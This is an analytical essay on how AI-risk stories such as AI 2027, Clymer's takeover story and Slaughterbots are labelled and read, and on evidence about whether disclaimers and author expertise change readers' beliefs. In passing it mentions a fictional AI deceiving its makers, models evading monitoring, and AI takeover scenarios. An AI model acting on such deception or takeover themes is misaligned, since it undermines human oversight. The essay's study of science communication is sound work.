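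Readers may also misunderstand the research published with *AI 2027* by assuming that the team ran its models and then wrote up the result as a story. According to Lifland, that is roughly true of the forecasts of computing power and AI goals. The forecasts of timelines and the speed of subsequent progress came later and changed less in the story, and he described them as mainly an explanation of the team's reasoning.

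### The most likely year and the median year

The year in the title caused the most confusion. When the team began writing in early 2024, Kokotajlo's median forecast for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) was 2027. The team now defines AGI as AI that is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. By publication in April 2025, his median had moved to 2028 and Lifland's was 2031, according to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. In his launch post on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander explained that the story stayed in 2027 because that was still Kokotajlo's modal prediction and it would be "annoying to change". Lifland told Filan that moving events to 2028 or 2029 would have been a lot of work.

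The mode comes before the median here because AGI can arrive at most a few years earlier than people expect, but it can arrive decades later. Harms found the same pattern on the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, where forecasts for AGI peaked around the end of 2027 but had medians in 2031.

Setting the story at the median wouldn't have made it match all of Lifland's expectations. His more recent medians were about 2032 for an AI that automates coding and 2035 for AGI, but his median for the time between the two events was only about 1.25 years. The gap between the dates is longer because delays can accumulate at both stages, and the futures with very long delays push the later median back. A writer who put each event on its median date would spend three years on a step that Lifland thinks will probably take less than half as long. Any single story will misrepresent some of its author's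 expectations, so the author has to state them separately.

AI 2027 puts its caveat about timing in the first footnote. Harms complained that it was "tucked away" and wished that the team had warned readers "more visibly" that the scenario would probably look too fast. Lifland later said that the title helped to focus attention on the date more than the team had anticipated, and that some people were annoyed that the year wasn't the team's median forecast.

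On 22 November 2025, more than seven months after publication, the team added a paragraph to the foreword explaining that 2027 was the authors' modal year and that their medians were "somewhat longer". In its later clarification, the AI Futures Project conceded that it hadn't reported the old medians "very prominently". The difference between mode and median matters when measuring how far the authors have changed their minds. By November 2025, Kokotajlo was saying "around 2030", which was only about two years later than his previous median, but three years later than the date in the title.

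The team was more careful with its next scenario. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, is labelled "a recommendation, not a prediction", the reverse of the label on *AI 2027*. Alexander called it a "wish list" in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), and in an 80,000 Hours interview summarised by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo repeated that it wasn't a prediction. But the year in the title has a different meaning from the one in *AI 2027*. In the new scenario, the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Someone who saw only the two titles might conclude that the forecasters had moved their date by 13 years.

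### What the notes include

Some of these notes are more useful to readers than others, whether or not they change what readers believe. The table compares five works on five elements. The clearest separation between a work and an employer is in the notice MIRI placed above Harms's essay, a work of commentary, saying that pieces in the series represent only their named authors' views. *AI 2027* does nearly the reverse, citing experience at OpenAI in support of its scenario.

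| Work | Genre label | Probability | Purpose | Separation from employer | Sources for details |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clymer, "How AI Might Take Over in 2 Years" | Neither a prediction nor "pure fantasy" | Only in the interview | To help prevent such a future | Only in Labenz's introduction | A chart of real results, based on about a year of data |
| Christiano, *Another (outer) alignment failure story* | Story | Rough percentiles for its main assumptions | To think through what happens if alignment is hard | None | Credits earlier failure stories |
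| Clark, "Tech Tales" and other stories | Fiction | None | Sometimes stated, as in *Import AI 458* | Indirect: his website lists the stories as a hobby | Lists of inspirations |
| Ngo, stories on LessWrong | Short story, fable or "AI autofiction" | None | To explore possible futures | None | None |
| Kokotajlo and co-authors, *AI 2027* | Best guess | Modal year, with longer medians first in a footnote and later in the foreword | Predictive accuracy and debate | Not needed: their own organisation published it | Footnotes, research supplements and about 25 tabletop exercises |

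## Do readers discount fiction, and does an expert author change that?

In most experiments, labelling a text "fiction" makes little difference to what people believe after reading it. Psychologists have tested this for decades by presenting the same text as either invented or true, though some of the evidence is weaker than summaries of it suggest. Nobody seems to have tested the words "not a prediction", but a reader who takes them seriously should believe rather less of the story that follows.

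### One murder under several labels

In the first experiment of *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives* (Green and Brock, 2000), 97 students read a nine-page account, taken from a non-fiction bestseller, of a psychiatric patient stabbing a little girl to death in a shopping mall. About half read it as a newspaper report. The others read it as a short story from a fiction magazine, with a notice that any resemblance to real people was coincidental. The students then gave their views on matters that the story only hints at, such as how often stabbings happen in Ohio malls and whether psychiatric patients should be free to go out unsupervised. The two groups gave much the same answers.

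Absorption in the story mattered more. Green and Brock call this "transportation" and measured it with questions such as how easily readers could picture the events and whether their minds had wandered. The more absorbed half of the readers thought violence more likely than the other half did. In a second experiment, Green and Brock asked 69 students to go back through the story and circle anything that rang false. The more absorbed readers circled about four things on average, and the others between ten and eleven.

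Green and Brock questioned another 50 students several weeks before they read the story, and the students' earlier beliefs didn't predict how absorbed they became. This is evidence against the explanation that people who already feared violence found the story more gripping. In a later experiment, instructions that made readers less absorbed also left them less convinced.

The result about the label has a weakness, because about a third of the students in each of the first two experiments couldn't say correctly whether they had read fact or fiction, even though in the second the label was in bold at the top of every page. Among students who remembered correctly, the results conflict. In the first experiment, those who had read the story as fiction thought violence more likely than did those who had read it as news. In the second, those who had read it as news agreed more with the story on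 two other subjects.

The first experiment's groups were also small, with about 48 students under each label. Psychologists often measure effects in standard deviations, which describe how much people's answers vary. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 a large one. The experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of roughly 0.6 standard deviations, and would probably have missed a small one. But Green and Brock's third and fourth experiments had 274 and 258 students, and there too the label generally made no difference. In the third, they also presented the murder to some readers as a dream, which did not affect what those readers believed.

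Appel and Malečkar (2012), in *The Influence of Paratext on Narrative Persuasion*, tested a harsher label. (Paratext is the material around a text, such as a preface, a genre label or an author's name.) They divided 186 adults from a British online panel into four groups. Three groups read a shortened version of the same murder story, presented as non-fiction, as fiction or as a fake, meaning a story whose author had falsely claimed that it was true. The fourth group read an unrelated story by the same author. All the participants then rated how dangerous psychiatric patients are.

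| Story and label | Average rating of danger (1 to 7) | Difference from the unrelated story, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated story, no label | 3.90 | |
| Murder story, "non-fiction" | 4.79 | 0.96 |
| Murder story, "fiction" | 4.94 | 1.12 |
| Murder story, "fake" | 4.46 | 0.59 |

Fiction persuaded people as well as non-fiction did. When readers knew the story was fake, it still had more than half the effect it had when presented as true, and the difference between the two groups could have been due to chance. Only people who like to think hard, according to a personality questionnaire, were clearly less persuaded when they read the story as a fake than when they read it as non-fiction.

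These readers probably understood what fiction is. In a separate survey by Appel and Malečkar, 135 students rated how much they would trust the source of a story on a scale from 1 to 5. News averaged 4.15, fiction 2.71 and fake stories 1.70. So people report trusting fiction much less than news, but they learn about as much from it.

That may be more reasonable than it looks. Readers can infer from the label "fiction" that these events didn't happen, but not whether events of this kind do. A novelist could invent every detail of a murder and still give a fair picture of how such murders come about. Similarly, a reader can heed Clymer's disclaimer and still come to believe that an AI takeover could happen, but a reader who finishes the story expecting one by 2027 has ignored it.

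This evidence relies heavily on one story about a shocking crime. *Amazing but true* used story synopses, website anecdotes and narratives about relationships and war, and its readers seemed to rely more on factual stories than on fictional ones when they updated their beliefs about the world. Labeling a story as fact or fiction may therefore matter more for some subjects than for others, and nobody has shown whether future AI is one of them.

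### False facts and general warnings

Beliefs about danger can't easily be scored as right or wrong, so other psychologists have put plainly false statements into stories and counted how many readers come to believe them. Prentice, Gerrig and Bailis (1997), in *What readers bring to the processing of fictional texts*, gave students stories in which characters make weak or unsupported claims, for example that mental illness is contagious. Some stories were set at the students' own university and others at a different one. Only those set at the other university had a significant effect on what the students believed, which suggested that people check a story more carefully when they know its setting.

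If so, people who work at AI companies should be fairly resistant to being persuaded by stories about AI companies. But when Wheeler, Green and Brock (1999) repeated the experiment exactly, three times, in *Fictional narratives change beliefs*, the setting no longer protected students. They again became more willing to accept the characters' claims, including blatantly false ones.

Marsh, Meade and Roediger (2003), in *Learning Facts From Fiction*, tested whether readers pick up general knowledge from stories. A character might mention a wish to cross the Atlantic, "the world's largest ocean", and a quiz after a short delay would ask which ocean is the largest. Across three experiments, readers used what they had read in the stories, whether it was right or wrong, and reading the stories more than once increased the effect. Readers knew they were drawing on the stories, but they also became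 more likely to think they had known the facts before the experiment, even when the "fact" was an error that people rarely make on their own.

Learning from fiction is usually sensible, since novels contain many true facts about places, jobs and history. It becomes a problem when true and invented details look alike. A reader of Clymer's story could easily remember the invented schedule for mirror life as fact, along with the biologists' real warning.

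Marsh and Fazio (2006), in *Learning errors from fiction*, found that students warned that the stories contained errors relied on those errors as much as students who weren't warned. Using stories at a sixth-grade reading level, which should have left more attention free for checking, didn't help either. Readers relied on the errors less when they had to press a key each time they noticed one. However, they still repeated about 5% of the errors they had spotted, according to Dreyer's (2013) summary of the work on the psychology blog OnFiction.

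A preface to an AI story is a general warning, the kind that failed. The key-press is more like a footnote marking a single claim as invented, though the reader has to do more. An error about the largest ocean is also much easier to spot than one about how fast an AI could design a pathogen. Most readers don't know enough to check the pathogen claim, and in some cases nobody knows the answer.

Warnings work somewhat better against ordinary persuasion, where the message is an argument. Appel and Malečkar cite a 2003 meta-analysis by Wood and Quinn of experiments that warned people a persuasive message was coming. The warned audiences still moved slightly toward the message, compared with people who received neither the message nor a warning. But those warnings concerned the message's topic or its intent to persuade, and Appel and Malečkar knew of no study that had told readers beforehand what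 a story's author hoped to make them believe. Clymer comes close to doing this when he explains that he wants to help prevent what he describes, but it is unclear whether this makes readers more careful or more sympathetic.

Some conditions make readers more careful. *Credible narrators and misinformed readers*, a 2023 paper, describes work by Rapp and colleagues, who placed true and false statements in fantasy and science-fiction stories. Readers absorbed fewer of the false statements from these than from stories with realistic settings, perhaps because a strange world reminds them that its facts may differ from those of the real one. This might protect readers of Clark's odder Tech Tales, but it would do less for readers of the more realistic *Red Heart* or *AI 2027*.

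Psychologists disagree about why the label has so little effect. Some think absorbed readers don't stop to argue with a story, and Green and Appel (2024) still list lower resistance to persuasion among the likely results of absorption. Others think people store facts without recording their source. *Memory of fictional information* (2023) argues that keeping track of sources can't by itself explain how people tell fact from fiction, and that no unified theory of the difference exists yet. If absorption is the cause, a better-written story needs a stronger warning, but the time since reading matters more than the quality of the writing if the cause is memory.

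### After two weeks

Appel and Richter (2007), in *Persuasive Effects of Fictional Narratives Increase Over Time*, tested how a story's effect on beliefs changes over time. Their 81 participants read either a story containing true and false claims about the world or an unrelated story. Some rated their agreement with the claims immediately, and others two weeks later. The false claims had a large effect immediately and a larger one after two weeks. People were also less sure of their beliefs just after reading, but their confidence had returned to normal after two weeks. Appel and Richter took this as a sign that the new beliefs had merged with ordinary knowledge.

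This is an example of the sleeper effect, a delayed rise in a message's influence. Appel and Richter, citing a 2004 meta-analysis by Kumkale and Albarracín, explain that it can happen when people receive a message together with a reason to doubt it, such as an unreliable source. Hovland and Weiss proposed in 1951 that people still remember the message but stop connecting it with its source. Later researchers suggested that memory of the source fades faster than memory of the message. In both explanations, the message gains influence because people stop discounting it. For a short story, the reason for doubt is the knowledge that it is fiction.

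The result was unexpected because general theories of persuasion predict that beliefs fade unless people have thought hard about the arguments behind them. But if the participants were evenly divided, each of the four groups had only about 20 people, and the people tested after two weeks weren't the ones tested at the start. Marsh and colleagues found a more complicated pattern with general knowledge, where the effects of their stories after a week were strongest for facts the researchers had already asked about in the first session. Whether an idea from a story lasts may therefore depend as much on recalling it as on doubts about it fading over time.

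If disclaimers fade from memory in this way, an expert's name should fade too. A reader who no longer remembers where an idea came from has forgotten both the note saying "not a prediction" and the author's job at Redwood, so any extra belief that came from the job ought to shrink. That belief would return whenever an interviewer or a news report mentioned the job again, whether or not they also repeated the disclaimer.

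### Experts inside the story

When psychologists have varied expertise in experiments on fiction, they have usually given it to a character rather than the author. OnFiction's *Research Bulletin* (2013) describes an experiment by Appel and Mara in which a character recommends fuel-efficient driving. In the version some readers saw, the character is a respected expert on the environment. That expertise is part of the fiction, so readers have no real career to look up.

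*Credible narrators and misinformed readers* (2023) did the same with the narrator. In the first of its three experiments, 72 students read two stories containing factual errors, one told by a reliable narrator and one by an unreliable narrator. They later repeated 41% of the reliable narrator's errors and 32% of the unreliable narrator's. Nearly all of this difference came from a story about a medical student, who was either studious or careless. In the other story, about an ocean voyage, it made little difference whether the narrator was a thoughtful person or an oddball, so expertise seems to have mattered more than character.

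The second experiment therefore focused on expertise. Fifty-two students read a story told by a woman called Wanda, who either knew a great deal about her subject and had an excellent memory, or knew little and had a poor one. They repeated 53% of the knowledgeable Wanda's errors and 39% of the ignorant Wanda's. In the third experiment, 105 students quickly judged statements as true or false, and they accepted 71% of the knowledgeable Wanda's errors and 58% of the ignorant Wanda's. Wanda's expertise made no difference to how well students remembered the correct facts.

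A gap of about 14 percentage points is substantial, and it is the best evidence here that readers of fiction respond to expertise. But every reader had either a good narrator or a bad one, and none had an ordinary one for comparison. The students may have believed the expert more than they would an ordinary narrator, or they may have believed the other narrator less because she kept admitting that her memory was poor. Only the first possibility matters for a story by an alignment researcher, because the alternative author would be a competent novelist with no special knowledge of AI.

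Wanda's memory was also hard for the students to miss. A full page introduced her before the story began, and she kept mentioning her memory throughout. People often overlook a source that is less prominent. In earlier experiments by Sparks and Rapp, which *Credible narrators* also describes, a preface told readers whether an informant in the story was trustworthy. In three of the four experiments, this had no effect on the conclusions readers drew about other characters. It made a difference only when readers were told both to attend to the informant's credibility and to judge the characters explicitly. A line in an author biography is closer in prominence to Sparks and Rapp's preface, while a podcast host's spending the first few minutes on the author's job is closer to the treatment of Wanda's memory.

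Students still repeated errors from the ignorant Wanda's story 39% of the time, whereas students who had read the correct fact gave the wrong answer only about 2% of the time. Taking away the source's credibility removed a quarter of the effect. The "fake" label on the murder story also left most of that story's effect in place.

### Stories about distant risks

Ocean names and shopping malls have little in common with superhuman AI. Two more recent experiments are more relevant, one because it uses scenarios about the future and the other because of its subject.

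Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The As-If Machine*, studied whether stories can make a remote danger feel real. The stories in the first experiment, with 1,007 American adults, were about cuts to science funding, and those in the second, with 894, were about a cyberattack on satellites. Neither experiment used stories about AI, but participants in the main group wrote theirs with an AI system. Each of them answered some questions about their life, and the system used the answers to write an opening scene, work out how the event would affect that person and sketch a plot. The participant then continued the story for six or seven minutes, while the system offered short continuations that they could accept or ignore.

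A second group read a fixed story on the same topic by experts. The satellite story was a scenario from a NATO workshop, similar to the vignettes AI Impacts collected. A third group used the writing system for something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. The table shows, in standard deviations, how much more the main group changed than each of the others.

| Outcome | Topic | Compared with reading the fixed story | Compared with irrelevant writing |
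|---|---|---|---|
| How close the risk feels | Science funding | 0.36 | 0.80 |
| How close the risk feels | Satellites | 0.38 | 0.90 |
| Support for policies | Science funding | 0.16 | 0.10 (not significant) |
| Support for policies | Satellites | 0.54 | 0.67 |

Co-writing made both risks feel closer by almost the same amount, but it changed opinions about satellite policy much more than opinions about science funding. Ashkinaze and colleagues suspect that people's views on science funding were already more settled because the news had covered it about 30 times as much. In the science-funding experiment, the effects were also larger among people who knew little about the subject.

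Most readers of AI fiction don't write it with a machine, so the fixed stories are the better comparison. Subtracting one column of the table from the other gives a rough estimate of their effects. Reading the expert story made the risks feel closer than irrelevant writing did, by about 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations. But support for policies rose by only about 0.13 for satellites and didn't rise at all for science funding. These effects are far smaller than the murder story's effect on opinions about psychiatric patients. An AI story could well make a takeover feel like a real and present danger without changing what readers want governments to do about it.

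Participants' comments also support the earlier worry that detail can make a story either more or less convincing. In the science-funding story, patients waited 14 months to see a specialist. This detail was the second most common subject of both praise and complaints, because some participants found that it made the problem concrete and others didn't believe it. In the satellite experiment, over a third of the substantive complaints were about plausibility, and one person called the story "a bit too doomsday to be believable". Even so, opinions moved further in that experiment. Ashkinaze and colleagues measured everything immediately after the task, so the effects may have faded or grown since.

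Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, did use writing about AI, and tested it on people who know the field. The survey went to 1,090 people, mainly authors of machine-learning papers, and 111 replied. Each rated their agreement with nine statements, such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated", then read a short passage and rated the statements again. Field assigned one of four passages at random:

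- an essay by Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher and textbook author, on the dangers of misaligned AI
- Bill Joy's "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", an older warning that is mostly about other technologies
- part of "Situational Awareness", a series of essays forecasting rapid progress toward superhuman AI, by Leopold Aschenbrenner, who used to work at OpenAI
- a WIRED article about AI that mentions neither superhuman AI nor extinction, as a baseline

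None of the passages changed the experts' views by a statistically significant amount. Their answers moved slightly toward more concern, but the Aschenbrenner passage, which Field chose as a vivid and emotional scenario, moved them about as much as the WIRED article did. Russell's essay got the highest ratings for being plausible and convincing. One participant dismissed the passage they read as "the usual dramatic narrativization of events".

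Vivid scenarios may still work on experts. Field used no fictional passages, and only 87 people got past the reading stage. That is about 22 for each passage, so Field could have missed anything short of a large difference. The participants also had years of experience in the field, which should make them among the hardest readers to persuade if Ashkinaze and colleagues are right about settled views.

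Crediting Russell's better ratings to his reputation would be equally wrong, because the four passages differed in argument, style and subject as well as author. Readers may have trusted a famous professor, or his argument may have been better. To separate the two, an experimenter would have to give people the same passage under different names.

Appel and Malečkar recommended research of this kind in 2012. Their example was a Herta Müller novel narrated by a man deported from Romania after the Second World War. Readers might be influenced by knowing that Müller is a woman, had lived in Romania and won the Nobel Prize. Nobody appears to have run such an experiment on AI fiction. A simple version would give the same story to four groups of readers. Two groups would see an alignment researcher named as the author, and two would see a novelist with no connection to AI. One group in each pair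 would also read a disclaimer. All the readers would then estimate the chance of any AI takeover and the chance of one happening as it does in the story, because a good disclaimer should lower the second estimate much more than the first.

The experiment would need about 400 readers for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two versions. None of these studies had that many readers in a single group.

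## What does the author's job add to a story?

How much an author's job should add to readers' belief in a story depends on what readers infer from the job. They might infer that the author has seen unpublished results, understands the technology, is good at predicting how it will develop, or sincerely believes what the story suggests. Any of these can be true without the others. An accountant at OpenAI may know next year's computing budget without understanding how to train a model, and an excellent engineer may be bad at forecasting.

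An author's job matters even when readers know the plot is invented, because they rely on authors for background facts. Clymer invented OpenMind and U3, but he has the company train U3 by setting it programming and maths problems and reinforcing the reasoning that leads to correct answers. A reader new to the subject will probably conclude, correctly, that real companies do this. Currie and Levinson (2017) argue in *An Error Concerning Noses* that such a reader assumes that a general rule about causes holds in the story, that it holds there because the author thinks it holds in reality, and that the author is reliable on the matter. An author's job is mainly evidence for the last assumption. In *Truth and Trust in Fiction*, Ichino and Currie doubt that readers can rely much on trust in authors. They consider readers' inferences precarious even for uncontroversial facts, and more so for an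 author's perspective on questions of value, which readers have little hope of checking. Friend (2023), in *Fiction, Belief and Understanding*, is more positive about learning facts from fiction, and argues that such learning helps explain several of the other benefits people claim for reading fiction.

### Four grounds for trust

When people call an author an insider, they probably mean that the author has access to unpublished facts. The label is justified only if the author recently worked at the company concerned, in a job that involved those facts. Even then, employees usually owe their employer confidentiality, so the details they feel free to publish are unlikely to be secret. If the work is fiction, readers also can't tell a leaked fact from an invented one from the text alone. And someone who knows one company's plans may know nothing about its rivals' plans.

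Technical understanding is easier to establish, since researchers publish work that others can check. An author's technical understanding is a good reason to take them seriously on how training shapes a model or how a model might evade monitoring. But it gives readers little reason to trust the scenes in Clymer's story where staff from the National Security Agency and US Cyber Command help OpenMind protect U3 from foreign governments.

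A job title is poor evidence of forecasting skill, even if it includes the word "forecasting". A list of the author's dated predictions, including the wrong ones, would be better evidence. The skill may also be narrow, so someone who predicts next year's test scores well may not be especially good at predicting wars.

Evidence of an author's sincerity comes from what they give up. Kokotajlo refused to sign OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement, though he stood to lose millions of dollars in equity. Readers can reasonably conclude that he isn't repeating OpenAI's views for money. Resigning is weaker evidence by itself, because people leave jobs for many reasons. Even the refusal doesn't show that his forecast for superhuman AI is right. People often make sacrifices for false beliefs, and he refused in order to stay free to criticise OpenAI, not to defend a forecast.

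Clymer's decision to buy a bio shelter is more closely connected to his story. It shows that he takes the danger seriously, but the purchase would make about as much sense if he put the chance of an AI takeover at 5% instead of 40%.

### What Clymer and Ngo draw on

When Labenz introduced Clymer's story on Cognitive Revolution, he called Clymer's employer, Redwood, one of the most important independent AI safety organisations in the world. He also praised its research on controlling AI systems and named some of Clymer's better-known colleagues. That research is relevant to the parts of the story in which U3 deceives its makers, but much less relevant to the two-year schedule. Clymer relied on public sources when he explained in the interview why he thought progress could be so fast.

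One was the chart of task lengths. Clymer said that in about a year, AI agents had gone from two-minute software tasks to two-hour ones. The times are how long the tasks would take a person with no prior knowledge of the project. This is a 60-fold increase, and another year at the same rate would give

2 hours × 60 = 120 hours

or three 40-hour weeks. That fits Clymer's remark that the line leads to something like a software contractor in about a year. He also warned that a year of data is not much to extrapolate from, and the answer is very sensitive to the rate. If the task length doubled half as many times in the second year, it would grow by √60, or about 7.7 times, and reach only 15 hours. That is two working days instead of three weeks. Anyone with the chart can do this calculation, and working at Redwood doesn't make it much easier to know which rate is right.

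Clymer's other main source was an essay by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Clymer said people had worked out the "secret sauce", which was much more reinforcement learning, a method in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. When Petersson asked whether he meant people inside the labs, Clymer said yes, but explained that his understanding came from reading Amodei. Clymer thought such training runs had probably cost around $10 million in 2024 and might reach $100 million or even $1 billion within the next year. A listener who remembered only the remark about the secret sauce could easily think Clymer had revealed something confidential.

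Anyone can read both sources, but the chart is easier to check because readers can compare it with new test results as they come out. To rely on Amodei's essay, they have to trust him, because they can't inspect Anthropic's training runs. Clymer had to trust him too, and Amodei runs a company that benefits when investors expect rapid progress.

Ngo has a stronger claim to know about forecasting. Manifold describes the governance team at OpenAI, where Ngo worked, as focused on forecasting the capabilities and risks of advanced AI, but it says the stories in *The Gentle Romance* explore AI's psychological and social effects. Forecasting work might help Ngo judge when people will have glasses with a capable AI assistant, but it is much less help in deciding whether a man who lives more and more through such an assistant is living well, or is still the same person.

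Ichino and Currie think readers should be most careful about trusting an author on questions of value like these. Manifold also calls Ngo a philosopher, which may be a better qualification for writing about such questions than having worked at OpenAI. Readers have some relevant experience of their own, and one who disagrees with Ngo about love isn't necessarily missing any technical facts.

### An expert vouches for a film

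Unlike Clymer and Ngo, who wrote their own stories, Stuart Russell vouches for fiction mostly by other people in the 2017 film *Slaughterbots*. In the film, which lasts less than eight minutes, the chief executive of an invented arms company shows an audience a tiny drone that can recognise a face, fly up to a person's head and set off an explosive charge. Unknown attackers then use such drones to kill members of Congress and students. After the story ends, Russell appears as himself and tells viewers that the film is "more than just speculation", because it shows the results of combining and shrinking existing technologies.

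Russell explained how he came to make *Slaughterbots* in an interview with Crowder (2017) for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. A senior US defence official had assured him, in all seriousness, that there was no risk of autonomous weapons taking over the world like Skynet in the *Terminator* films. Russell worried instead that a few people could launch as many of these weapons as they wanted. He wrote a one-page outline to make this clear, but the film used little of it. The idea for the executive's presentation came entirely from the production company, and the drone was computer-generated.

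Russell understood the technology. He told Crowder that it needed no research breakthroughs, and that a good team could, in a few months, build a drone that found a particular person inside a building and gave them a rose. A miniature, mass-produced weapon would take more work, but he guessed that a wartime crash programme could produce one in less than two years. He also knew more about arms control than most computer scientists. Russell (2022) recalled spending over a decade working on verification for the nuclear test ban treaty.

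Russell was more careful about defences. Crowder asked whether the executive was just being a salesman when he claimed that nothing could stop the drones. "Well, of course, he would say that—wouldn't he?" Russell answered. He said he knew of no effective countermeasures, but that he knew nothing about classified work. His speech at the end of the film doesn't include that caveat.

Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, had led the working group behind the US Defense Department's policy on autonomous weapons. In IEEE Spectrum's *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017), he wrote that the film "works great" as propaganda but "fails miserably" as an argument for a ban. He accepted that the technology existed but objected to the film's other assumptions. Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018) reprinted his list of them: governments would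 mass-produce the drones as weapons of mass destruction, there would be no effective defence, governments would fail to keep the drones from terrorists, and terrorists would be capable of large coordinated attacks. Scharre thought these assumptions ranged from questionable to "completely fanciful".

Russell, Anthony Aguirre, Ariel Conn and Max Tegmark replied in the same magazine in January 2018. They wrote that they and many other experts still found it plausible that autonomous weapons could become weapons of mass destruction. They also argued that history contradicts the claim that a ban would be ineffective or harmful, and called it wishful thinking to expect an unregulated arms race to make people safer. The table compares the two sides, including their other statements.

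| Issue | Russell | Scharre |
|---|---|---|
| Can engineers build such a drone? | Yes, without new research | Yes, the technology exists |
| Can anyone defend against swarms? | Knows of no effective defence, but has no knowledge of classified work | Yes, with jamming, microwaves, nets, other drones or even chicken wire |
| Could terrorists use them for mass killing? | Yes, if countries mass-produce them | Attacks will grow, but probably not to that scale |
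| Would a treaty help? | Yes, by preventing mass production, as with chemical weapons | It wouldn't stop terrorists from making crude weapons |

Russell and Scharre agree about what is technically feasible, which is the question an AI researcher is best placed to answer. Scharre closed the exchange in IEEE Spectrum's *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons* (2018) by writing that people who agree about feasibility can still disagree about what will happen, and that these disagreements have as much to do with politics and institutions as with engineering. Viewers who trusted Russell that the drone could be built therefore had much less reason to trust the film about the massacres.

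Scharre's experience is more relevant to defences and terrorism, but it doesn't settle those questions either. He told Breaking Defense that people have more incentive to work on countermeasures as a threat grows. That is sensible, but the countermeasures may still arrive too late or fail to protect a crowded street. Russell told the same publication that mass production was the remaining barrier, which is why he thinks a treaty could work even if anyone can build a single drone.

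Later evidence has given more support to the technical claims. In April 2018, a Swiss government centre tested a three-gram explosive charge on a model head and concluded that a victim would be very unlikely to survive. When Russell presented the film at a UN meeting in Geneva, the Russian ambassador angrily asked why they were discussing science fiction, saying such weapons couldn't exist for another 25 or 30 years. But a Turkish manufacturer had revealed its Kargu drone earlier in the year of the meeting. According to a 2021 UN report that Russell cites, Kargus autonomously hunted down retreating fighters in Libya in 2020.

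However, the current Kargu is about the size of a dinner plate, and the Libyan attacks were nothing like the film's mass killings. After a non-government group sent 13 homemade drones against a Russian air base in Syria, Scharre had also predicted that such groups would carry out larger and more autonomous drone attacks. He didn't expect such drones to become weapons of mass destruction, so the Libyan attacks don't show that he was wrong.

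Many of Russell's AI colleagues thought the executive's presentation was real. He takes this as a sign of how advanced the technology already was in 2017, though it may be as much a sign of how good the computer graphics were. Their technical knowledge didn't stop them from mistaking fiction for fact, perhaps because they knew such a drone was possible and had no reason to know every arms company.

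### Former employees

An author who has worked at a frontier lab may have picked up its assumptions as well as inside knowledge. SE Gyges, a pseudonymous critic of *AI 2027*, made this argument about Kokotajlo. SE Gyges considered the scenario close to a pitch to investors in OpenAI, which was trying to raise $40 billion at the time. The story is about "OpenBrain", a company much like OpenAI, whose only named competitor is a weaker Chinese company. OpenBrain becomes enormously profitable shortly before SE Gyges expected the real OpenAI to run out of money.

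SE Gyges suspected that Kokotajlo had absorbed OpenAI's view of the world. SE Gyges didn't accuse him of taking money to promote the company, and thought his refusal to sign the non-disparagement agreement was strong evidence against that. A company raising money has good reason to look for and repeat facts that make its technology seem valuable, and little reason to look for facts that make it seem less valuable. Even if nobody lies, people who work there for years will hear far more of one side. Leaving over safety doesn't necessarily correct this, because an employee can reject the company's safety policies and keep its other assumptions. SE Gyges compared the scenario's warnings to the complaints of someone who has left a religion but still holds most of its beliefs.

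One of SE Gyges's examples was the use of benchmarks, which are standard tests of what AI systems can do. SE Gyges answered "maybe" to three questions: whether the tests behind *AI 2027*'s forecasts measure useful ability, whether scores will keep rising at the same rate, and whether a system that does very well on them will greatly speed up research. SE Gyges complained that the scenario tends to assume whichever answer would be worth most to OpenAI. Another participant in the discussion agreed that extrapolating the trends was a weak point, but asked what method would have been better. SE Gyges replied that relying on benchmarks was like looking for lost keys under a streetlight because that's where you can see.

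A reader who had known Kokotajlo before he joined OpenAI called the argument about bias "completely ridiculous". Most of the scenario's main authors had never worked at OpenAI or any other frontier lab. Kokotajlo had held broadly similar views for years before he worked at OpenAI, and had discussed them with this reader. He had also been willing to give up millions of dollars to keep his integrity. The reader found it arrogant to assume that people disagree because of a hidden bias, when they often have reasons.

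The money is good evidence that nobody bought Kokotajlo's opinions, but SE Gyges hadn't claimed that anybody did. Kokotajlo's earlier views are a better answer to SE Gyges, who conceded that he probably knew the general idea of AI improving itself long before he joined OpenAI in 2022, but doubted that he already held such specific views about which company would lead and how. *What 2026 looks like* can't settle whether he did, because it stops before the year in which *AI 2027*'s AIs greatly speed up AI research.

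SE Gyges also made two remarks that weaken the case for suspicion: that OpenAI's assumptions probably have more believers outside the company than inside it, and that the criticisms of the scenario would have been basically the same if Kokotajlo had never worked there. If so, readers who see OpenAI on an author's CV learn little about whether the author shares those assumptions. This kind of suspicion is also hard to limit, because most people who know a subject well have earned a living from it. SE Gyges pointed out that a think tank on AI safety benefits when people believe that AI companies need outside experts. Someone could say the same of Redwood, or object that Scharre was defending a policy he had helped to create.

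An author's past job is more useful for deciding what to check. If the author used to work at OpenAI, readers might look closely at whether one company could stay so far ahead, or whether having the most computing power matters as much as the author thinks. They can do this without judging the author's motives. In the same discussion, SE Gyges had offered to bet any amount that OpenAI's coding assistants wouldn't make its research 50% faster than its competitors' in early 2026. Another participant pointed out that the scenario compares OpenBrain's speed with what it would be without AI assistants, not with its competitors' speed. SE Gyges admitted the mistake but still doubted the 50% figure.

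## How were the short stories presented and read?

People who passed these stories on tended to keep whatever made them sound credible and to drop some of the authors' warnings. Hosts, publishers and reviewers also mentioned the author's job, sometimes emphasizing it more than the author had. The evidence is limited to a few podcast episodes, a bibliography, some publicity and several reviews. It shows that people have read the stories in these ways, but not how commonly. Some of the reviewers also had reasons to be generous. One had received a free copy, and another is a friend of the author.

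### From OpenMind to OpenAI

Clymer posted his story on X, and a few days later Lukas Petersson interviewed him about it for the podcast Audio Tokens. Labenz then combined an edited version of the interview with a synthetic reading of the story for Cognitive Revolution, where listeners heard 11 minutes of talk, much of it about real AI companies, before the story began.

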